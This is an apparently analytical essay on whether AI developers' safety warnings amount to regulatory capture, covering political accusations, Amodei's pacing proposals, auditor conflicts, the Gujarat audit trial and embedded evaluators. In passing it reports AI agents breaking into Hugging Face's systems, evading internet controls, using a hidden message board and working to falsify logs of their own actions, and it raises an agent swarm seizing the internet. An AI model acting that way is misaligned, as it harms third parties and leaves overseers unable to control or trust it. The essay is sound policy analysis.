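Senior figures in the Trump administration then made the same argument. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whom it benefits (Harrison, 2025). On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov,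 *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025).

Five months earlier, Sacks had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that companies were hyping them far beyond the evidence (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). By August 2026 he was attacking plans for an AI oversight body, a proposal he attributed to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China won.

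### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI systems now help to build their successors, so capabilities are improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He wrote that a swarm of agents somewhat more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer with the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would get an antitrust exemption so that they could agree on limits to the rate of progress. The United States would seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

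Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" without backing any particular policy. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express column responded with Stigler's theory that industries seek rules that benefit them.

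Sacks, by then out of government, replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026)). There is an economic case for his suspicion. Townhall reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. If the two companies agreed to slow down, each could spend less on training without falling behind the other. But developers outside the agreement would catch up, so a cartel would want a law that bound them too. Amodei does want regulation that covers companies unwilling to cooperate. A person who sincerely feared the technology would want the same, so we can't infer his motive from this part of his plan.

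Critics also object to who would do the evaluating. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR, the testing group Amodei gave as an example, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a conflict of interest, and any law that gave METR power over Anthropic's competitors would have to deal with them. They don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its published work has covered failures at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI.

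### Who could afford the rules?

Clark called Sacks's accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after the accusation, Amodei wrote in response that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.

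The exemption is good evidence against the claim that SB 53 was meant to hurt startups. Sacks's other claim, that Anthropic caused a "frenzy" of state laws, is weaker still. States considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and Anthropic's support for a few can't have caused most of the rest.

A threshold only moves the barrier to the point where a startup becomes big enough to compete at the frontier, though. The cost of complying matters then. When California's attorney general assessed the state's consumer privacy rules in 2019, the office expected small firms to bear a disproportionately high share of the compliance costs. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which is one version of what Amodei wants from everyone. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of Anthropic's $81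 billion in annualised revenue. The same contract would take 40% of the revenue of a developer making $500 million a year. A smaller company would presumably need a smaller contract, but much of an evaluator's work is the same however many customers a model has.

Townhall argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb, and then names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. These claims conflict, because by Townhall's own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could pay for audits more easily than Anthropic.

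The worry about Meta makes more sense for its open-weight models. In July 2026 Amodei denied wanting to ban such models, and said that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing" (Capital Brief). But the same test can restrict open models more than closed ones. If testers find that a model helps people make a pathogen, a developer that runs it as a service can block those questions and close the accounts of people who keep asking. A developer can't do either once it has published the model, so it might have to withhold a release that a closed competitor could go ahead with.

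I think this is the most plausible version of the charge that safety rules favour incumbents. The unequal burden is also easiest to justify here, because the rule burdens open models more for a reason: their dangers are harder to control. Whether such a rule is fair depends on how dangerous the models are, and nobody can work that out from Amodei's commercial interests.

Whether a rule protects existing companies also depends on its form. Townhall cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years and could refuse a newcomer because existing airlines already served the route. A safety test would be much harder to use this way if the law fixed the pass mark in advance and required a decision within a set time. The queue Sacks describes is a good argument for the time limit.

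### The opposite charge: keeping the rules voluntary

Other critics believe that developers use safety to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and lobbying to change it. Wu's example of avoidance was file-sharing programs, some of which programmers had designed to make copyright law difficult to enforce. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety work can serve the same purpose as lobbying, because it persuades officials that the industry already has the problem under control.

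Their main example is testing. Developers promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and call the tests for that ability rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, they call the science of testing immature. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the science's "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word the year before. The companies then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and gives governments another reason to wait.

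The two claims aren't quite contradictory, since a test can be good enough to guide an engineer but too crude to justify a fine. But a company that sincerely makes both claims should accept binding tests once the science improves, and by the summer of 2026 Amodei was asking for such tests.

Yew and Judge also discuss Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from another model that applies written principles. They cite a European Parliament document that said the method "ensures" AI follows those principles. No training method ensures that, and the document is a good example of officials adopting a claim that makes a product look good. Yew and Judge say only that the techniques also affect the law, not that they fail to make AI safer.

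The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that governments' interest in existential risk brought them closer to the technology industry and produced mostly voluntary, industry-led work. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei's September plan could pre-empt government regulation while pressure for it is growing.

The Tribune expects the oversight body that Hassabis has proposed to give companies too much influence. Sacks thinks the same idea is a government agency in disguise. Either may turn out to be right, because the design isn't settled, but they can't both be. Critics who cite every safety proposal as evidence of regulatory capture should say which outcome they expect.

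### Capture without bad faith

Academic critics' arguments don't depend on anyone lying. Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI safety and regulatory capture*, whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, accepts that researchers, politicians and the public support safety rules, but warns that powerful organisations could use those rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, cites Metcalf for the view that AI is especially exposed to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

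In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that calls for new technology laws can turn "public fears into private moats". His case study is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy property developer had paid for a strict ballot initiative, and legislators rushed through their own bill to stop it. Industry lobbyists supplied some of the bill's language. Companies weakened its definitions rather than trying to defeat it, and large firms could meet the new requirements more easily than small ones. Dickinson adds that this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, and that the law did give people new rights.

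The case supports Dickinson's warning about drafting better than it supports the fear-mongering charge. The technology companies influenced the law even though they had not created the public's fear about privacy and had opposed the people voicing it.

Dickinson proposes passing fewer special laws and letting courts apply general ones, such as negligence law. This would give established companies fewer statutes to shape. It would also leave frontier risk largely to lawsuits filed after the harm, and no developer could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed a million people.

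### What each explanation predicts

| If the warnings are mainly... | The company should... |
|---|---|
| publicity | warn most before launches and share sales, and say little about its own failures |
| a way to burden competitors | support rules that cost others more, and drop them when they start to cost it more |
| a way to avoid binding law | offer voluntary standards whenever a binding rule is close |
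| sincere | accept some costs alone, and support rules that hurt its own business |

Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing its stock-market listing, which fits the publicity explanation. But he also admitted in it that incidents less severe than the Hugging Face attack had happened at Anthropic, and an executive who only wanted to impress investors could have left that out.

The industry as a whole doesn't usually lobby by warning of catastrophe. Birhane and colleagues found that, in news stories about regulation, companies most often argued that rules stifle innovation or amount to red tape. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the donors to Leading the Future have mostly fought regulation with these arguments. The charge of fear-mongering can therefore apply to only a few companies, above all Anthropic and, at times, OpenAI.

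The simplest explanation for OpenAI's changing requests on regulation is that it asks for what is politically possible at the time. Altman asked for licensing in 2023. In 2025, under a president who disliked regulation, the company asked for voluntary federal arrangements that would override state laws. On 9 September 2026, two months after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules. Neither a plan to shut out competitors nor a belief in 2023 that licences were needed to prevent a disaster fits this record, because either would have given OpenAI reason to keep asking for licensing in 2025.

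Anthropic's requests have grown steadily stricter, but the company has also grown:

| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | Annual revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No prescriptive rules yet | About $1 billion at the start of 2025 |
| October 2025 | Disclosure by the largest developers | $7 billion |
| November 2026 | Tests before training and release, with a government power to block either | $81 billion |

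In between, in January 2026, Amodei still thought transparency laws were "the right place to start", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to a wise but very slow tree. The evidence of danger grew over these two years, which would explain the change in his position if he is sincere, but Anthropic's ability to pay for compliance also grew about eightyfold, which would explain it if he is not. The sequence therefore can't settle whether he is sincere.

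### Costs accepted and costs avoided

The best evidence against Anthropic is that it has dropped promises that would have cost it money. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to stop development if the company could not show that the risks were under control. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to stop unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, the advocate who had criticised OpenAI over SB 53, and this change is on it. Calvin also lists deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the self-improvement that Amodei says is dangerous. He also objects to a draft bill for Congress that would have overridden much state law and, in his view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

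Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and supporting limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepted that these decisions were expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them. Export limits also hurt Chinese competitors, so supporting them is poor evidence of sacrifice. The government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop its two limits on military use (Fortune (2026)). That refusal is better evidence that the company will accept a loss, though the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, not catastrophe.

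The training pauses of 2026 are also hard to interpret. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and stopped more of it in September after an agent got around its internet controls. A company whose agents have just committed a break-in has to repair its security anyway, and its lawyers would probably advise a pause. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). No publicly reported disaster forced that delay, but outsiders don't know what the delay cost or whether the computers were ready on the original date.

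Employees have less to gain than their companies from rules that burden competitors, although many own shares. Some have called for slower progress in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall suspects a campaign, because the first accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund linked to Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Those links may explain how the post spread, but they don't explain why he resigned. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, so he probably gave up shares that would have been worth a great deal after the November listing.

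### Why a company may want a law but won't slow down alone

Accepting costs that competitors don't bear is a harder test than it sounds. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both worked carefully, but $7 billion if both rushed, because accidents would drive customers away. If only one rushed, it would earn $12 billion and the careful one $4 billion. Each earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn $7 billion. Under a law that made both work carefully, each would earn $3 billion more.

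In this example, a company that cared only about profit would refuse to slow down alone and lobby for the law, but a company that cared only about safety might do the same if it thought its competitor would use a lead recklessly. Dropping a unilateral pledge while calling for binding rules is therefore consistent with either motive.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, reached a related result with a formal model. One company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the adapter can make the product less safe, because the builder leaves the safety work to the adapter. Suitable minimums for both can make the product safer and leave both companies better off. The preprint calls this a "commitment mechanism", since each company can rely on the other's effort.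 The companies in the formal model are partners, not competitors, and the penalties for cheating are strict, so the result doesn't prove that Amodei's plan would work, but it does show that a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

Economists call such alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction and the bootleggers who supported them because they sold illegal alcohol. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. One company can contain both groups, with researchers who fear the technology and finance staff who see that the company can afford the rules. An executive can also hold both views, and may find it easier to believe in a danger when the remedy suits the company.

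A warning can also be true whatever the motive behind it. Amodei's finances have no effect on whether a swarm of agents could seize control of other people's computers. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents will break into systems nobody told them to attack, and the victim's own logs support it. Motive is most useful for judging claims that nobody else can check. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months has no support comparable to those logs, so readers have more reason to consider who is making it.

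### Observations that would separate the explanations

Private documents would be the most informative evidence. The tobacco companies' files showed that they believed in a danger they publicly denied. If the fear-mongering charge is right, an AI developer's files should show executives privately dismissing the catastrophes they describe in public. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may produce relevant internal emails. Messages showing that staff were alarmed would count against the charge.

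A company's position on liability is also evidence of its motives, because liability would cost a developer more as its products did more damage, while an audit costs much the same either way. Townhall notes that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability. A sincere person could still prefer testing, since compensation comes too late after a disaster. But if Anthropic opposed a bill that added liability to the tests it already supports, it would be harder to believe that the company wanted the rules for the public's sake.

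The credibility of a promise to slow down also depends on who can verify it. According to the New Indian Express column, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A company could therefore make the promise without keeping it. The promise becomes more credible if evaluators whom the company did not choose can watch the training and publish what they see, a condition that companies wanting only to appear restrained would resist.

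Amodei's November principles would let the government block a model's training or release. Calvin criticised a draft bill from Anthropic that, on his reading, made that power very hard to use. Anthropic can show which version it prefers when Congress writes the standard for blocking a model, and again if a regulator applies that standard to an Anthropic model.

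## Which measures would limit undue influence?

A law can make the public less dependent on executives' sincerity by having someone other than the developer choose the tests, or by protecting employees who report failures from being fired. But each measure addresses only one channel of influence. Publishing the names of election donors, for example, would not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May.

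| Measure | Channel it works against | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and safety plans | Withholding evidence | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | The developer decides what counts as an incident |
| Independent audits | Selective reporting | Illinois from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor |
| Evaluators inside companies | Secrecy about unreleased models | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | The company sets the terms |
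| Protection for outside researchers | Control over who may test | Missing from state frontier bills | Researchers risk losing access or facing lawsuits |
| Whistleblower protection | Silence among staff | California; Illinois from 2028 | May not cover talks with private evaluators |
| Declarations of interest | Company-funded research and testimony | Journals; partly in Congress | Few rules cover company money |
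| Limits on changing jobs | Privileged access | US federal law | They restrict lobbying, not hiring |
| Donor disclosure | Hidden election money | Super PACs; stricter in Arizona | Non-profits and shell companies |
| Public testing | Dependence on company tests | UK, US and EU | Voluntary in the UK and US |

### Incident reports and safety plans

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in stages, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement of who owns them and may not make materially false claims about catastrophic risk. From January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and report a critical incident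 within 72 hours, or within 24 if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the chance that a model gets around oversight, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. This matters because an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face.

The reporting duty may still have a gap. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a controlled test and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents worked on falsifying the logs of their own actions during a company test, and lawyers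 could dispute whether a test is still controlled once the agents have broken out of it. Legislators could avoid that dispute by making every break-in to someone else's systems reportable, whatever the damage.

Nobody has yet measured what these duties achieve. California's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mandatory reporting works much better if most of the 80 reached the state through SB 53 reports than if officials learned of them from subpoenas and newspapers. The fines are too small to do much by themselves. According to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*, Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million per violation, about 20 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate.

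### Who hires the auditor

Under a reporting law, the state still depends on the developer's account of its own conduct. From 2028, large developers must therefore pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, the first such requirement in any US state. The public will get a redacted summary, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will get the full report.

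These audits are independent only in a limited sense, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can presumably choose another the next year. State Representative Doug Fiefia told a panel in December that Utah lawmakers were looking for ways to prevent this conflict of interest, according to Keith. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, the head of the industry group CCIA, said that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. This matters because an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework may pass a company whose framework requires very little.

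Qualified auditors are also scarce. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that Illinois's law describes a profession that does not exist. Financial auditors have licences and shared accounting rules, but AI auditors have no equivalent. California is relying on a registry of auditors, which can keep out unqualified people and remove dishonest ones, but a developer that picks an auditor from the registry is still that auditor's client.

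### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factory pollution in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid. The system already had safeguards much like a registry's. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

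These safeguards failed. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to visit the plant three times and test the samples. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements and inventing the numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new arrangement, which had four parts:

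- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings had been.

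The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the independent agency also repeated readings at a random sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two groups.

At the plants that hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a very low number. Under the new arrangement, the rate of false reports fell to about 6%. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not from a better set of auditors.

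The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because Gujarat reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, though evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

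### What carries over to AI

The finding about hiring probably applies to AI auditors too. Certificates and rotation did not keep auditors honest while their clients could replace them. Credit rating is a closer parallel to AI auditing, because rating agencies depend heavily on a few big clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. An AI auditor with five possible clients would have a lot of business at stake with each.

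Other parts of the trial are harder to copy. Unlike pollution audits, AI audits have no agreed limit to measure against, and they are harder to repeat. A second technician can take another pollution reading at the same place, but a second AI audit team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough time. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants than with a handful of developers. If only three or four groups can do the work and each hopes for a contract from every developer, choosing among them at random will not make them independent. Gujarat often punished plants when it had evidence against them, but no state has yet had an AI audit to act on.

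A state could still use the parts that fit. Illinois will already charge developers a fee with their yearly statements, so it could collect the cost of the audit in the same way. It could also appoint the auditor itself, forbid the developer to dismiss it, and pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. If the auditor had misreported one result, the second team would have a 20% chance of checking it. The chance of checking at least one misreported result would be about 67% if there were five and about 89% if there were ten. An auditor who expects these checks has good reason to be careful even when most results go unchecked.

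### Evaluators inside the companies

Even an honest auditor may find problems too late if it sees only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of evaluation, but the dates of the attack support the argument.

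Anthropic and OpenAI now both have the embedded evaluators that they promised in September 2026, but on very different terms:

| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff, access since October | No prior approval; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological safety | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Partnership announced in September | Terms unsettled when announced |
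| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Public findings, after redaction |
| METR | OpenAI | Study of one very large training run | Public findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information from METR's reports, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports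 that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station inside large banks. However, Anthropic could end the programme because it is voluntary, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture fits the spirit of this rule poorly. Anthropic pays for its evaluation work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The American Conservative described the deal as a $1 billion payment to Accenture, but according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture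 on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least that much over five years.

An earlier METR project shows how much evidence redaction can hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

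Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, though withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, so readers at least knew how much they had to accept without being able to check it.

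OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of them can access the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI approves these employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

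OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that staff are often best placed to provide. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but thought the programme clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. He compared Goodfire's part in it to contract work for OpenAI.

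Evaluators also need enough people to use the access they get. Six people at Anthropic will have the same problem as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Those researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Employees and outside researchers

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues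 were now afraid to speak, which could weaken the new programme whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Whistleblower laws aim to reduce employees' fear of retaliation. The Illinois law prohibits retaliation and requires large developers to set up anonymous internal channels, and employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. But an employee who confides in a private evaluator may have no protection, because the evaluator is neither a state official nor part of the company. Legislators could close this gap by naming auditors and embedded evaluators as people staff may lawfully report to. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend protection beyond the few states that have acted.

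Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees who report wrongdoing are worth protecting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees brought to light 17% of the alleged frauds it studied at large US companies, compared with 10% for auditors. Financial auditors exposed few of these frauds despite having a mature profession and full access to the books, so new AI auditors will probably miss a lot too.

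Outside researchers need a safe harbour, which is a promise that they will not face legal action for their work if they follow set rules. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in ten state bills on frontier AI. One of them, Michigan's HB 4668, counts a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that developers must plan for. The bill doesn't restrict researchers, but a cautious developer could block people from using its model to look for security holes in response.

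A safe harbour protects researchers who test released models but does not give them access to a company's internal records. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for social media by letting vetted researchers apply through regulators for non-public data from the largest platforms. A similar rule for frontier AI developers could cover incident logs, with names and dangerous details removed.

### Declaring interests and changing jobs

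Most journals rely on researchers to declare their own funding. American medicine has a better system, in which drug and device companies have had to report their payments to doctors since 2013 and the government publishes them in a searchable database. A similar duty on AI developers would cover grants, computing credits and consulting fees. It would also have settled how many Meta-funded academics had failed to acknowledge the money.

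The House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to declare government grants and contracts, as well as money from foreign governments, but it does not ask them for a full list of payments from companies with an interest in the hearing. An academic who receives research money from an AI developer could therefore testify about AI law without disclosing that funding. Adding one question about such payments to the form would fix this with little extra work.

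Disclosure has limits, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the volunteers did not discount it enough. Officials should therefore use declarations of interest to find unconflicted experts, not to justify relying on conflicted ones.

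Restrictions on the jobs officials can take after leaving government are meant to limit the access companies gain by hiring them. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year or more after they leave, but it usually lets them take the job and advise colleagues who do the lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection as well as for expertise. A longer ban that also covered behind-the-scenes advice would reduce this advantage, but it could discourage engineers from joining government testing bodies, which already have trouble matching company salaries. A ban on lobbying would restrict these engineers much less than a ban on working in the industry.

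The same problem affects evaluators, who may hope for a job at the company they are judging. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. OpenAI wrote these rules for its own programme, so a law would still need to set a minimum for everyone.

### Election donors

Super PACs must name their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden if the named donor is a non-profit or a new corporation, as has happened on both sides of the AI debate. The DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors, has repeatedly failed in Congress. In 2022, Arizona voters approved a stronger rule requiring groups that spend heavily on campaign advertising to trace large contributions back to the original source, even if the money passed through several organisations.

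A donor disclosure rule would help voters and reporters more than it would reduce spending. Leading the Future's best-known donors gave millions under their own names, although the publicity may be why the network didn't receive Greg Brockman's second donation. The rule would also apply to Public First Action. Any of its donors who work for rival developers might fear for their jobs, but a reporting threshold of several thousand dollars would protect small donors without hiding the companies or their founders.

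### Public testers and private overseers

A government with its own testers depends less on company reports and can repeat an auditor's work. Britain put an initial £100 million into the body that became its AI Security Institute, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion in evaluation over five years. A public institute can spend less if it mainly checks a sample of results, but it needs a legal right of access to the models, which the British and American institutes lack. Public testers can also come under political pressure, as Anthropic's treatment by the Pentagon suggests, so they need protection from both ministers and companies.

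Some people would rather leave most of the oversight to private bodies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license several private organisations to certify developers who meet a high standard of care. Developers who chose to join would be protected from some lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models.

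Ball's case against a single central regulator is mostly about speed and uncertainty. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a legal definition can go out of date before an agency revises it. For example, thresholds based on the computing power used in training missed a new kind of reasoning model that was clearly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the company rather than each model, and let the private bodies try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. If one method failed, the others would still be running, whereas a mistake by a single regulator would affect every developer. A company would also have to win over more than one organisation to capture the system.

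But companies could capture private overseers too, and perhaps more easily. A body that depends on developers' fees has a reason to make certification easy, and a developer that dislikes one certifier can move to another, much as plants in Gujarat could shop for a cheap report. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom and would have the government oversee the private bodies. That oversight would require officials who understood frontier models well enough to recognise a bad certificate, and governments are short of that expertise.

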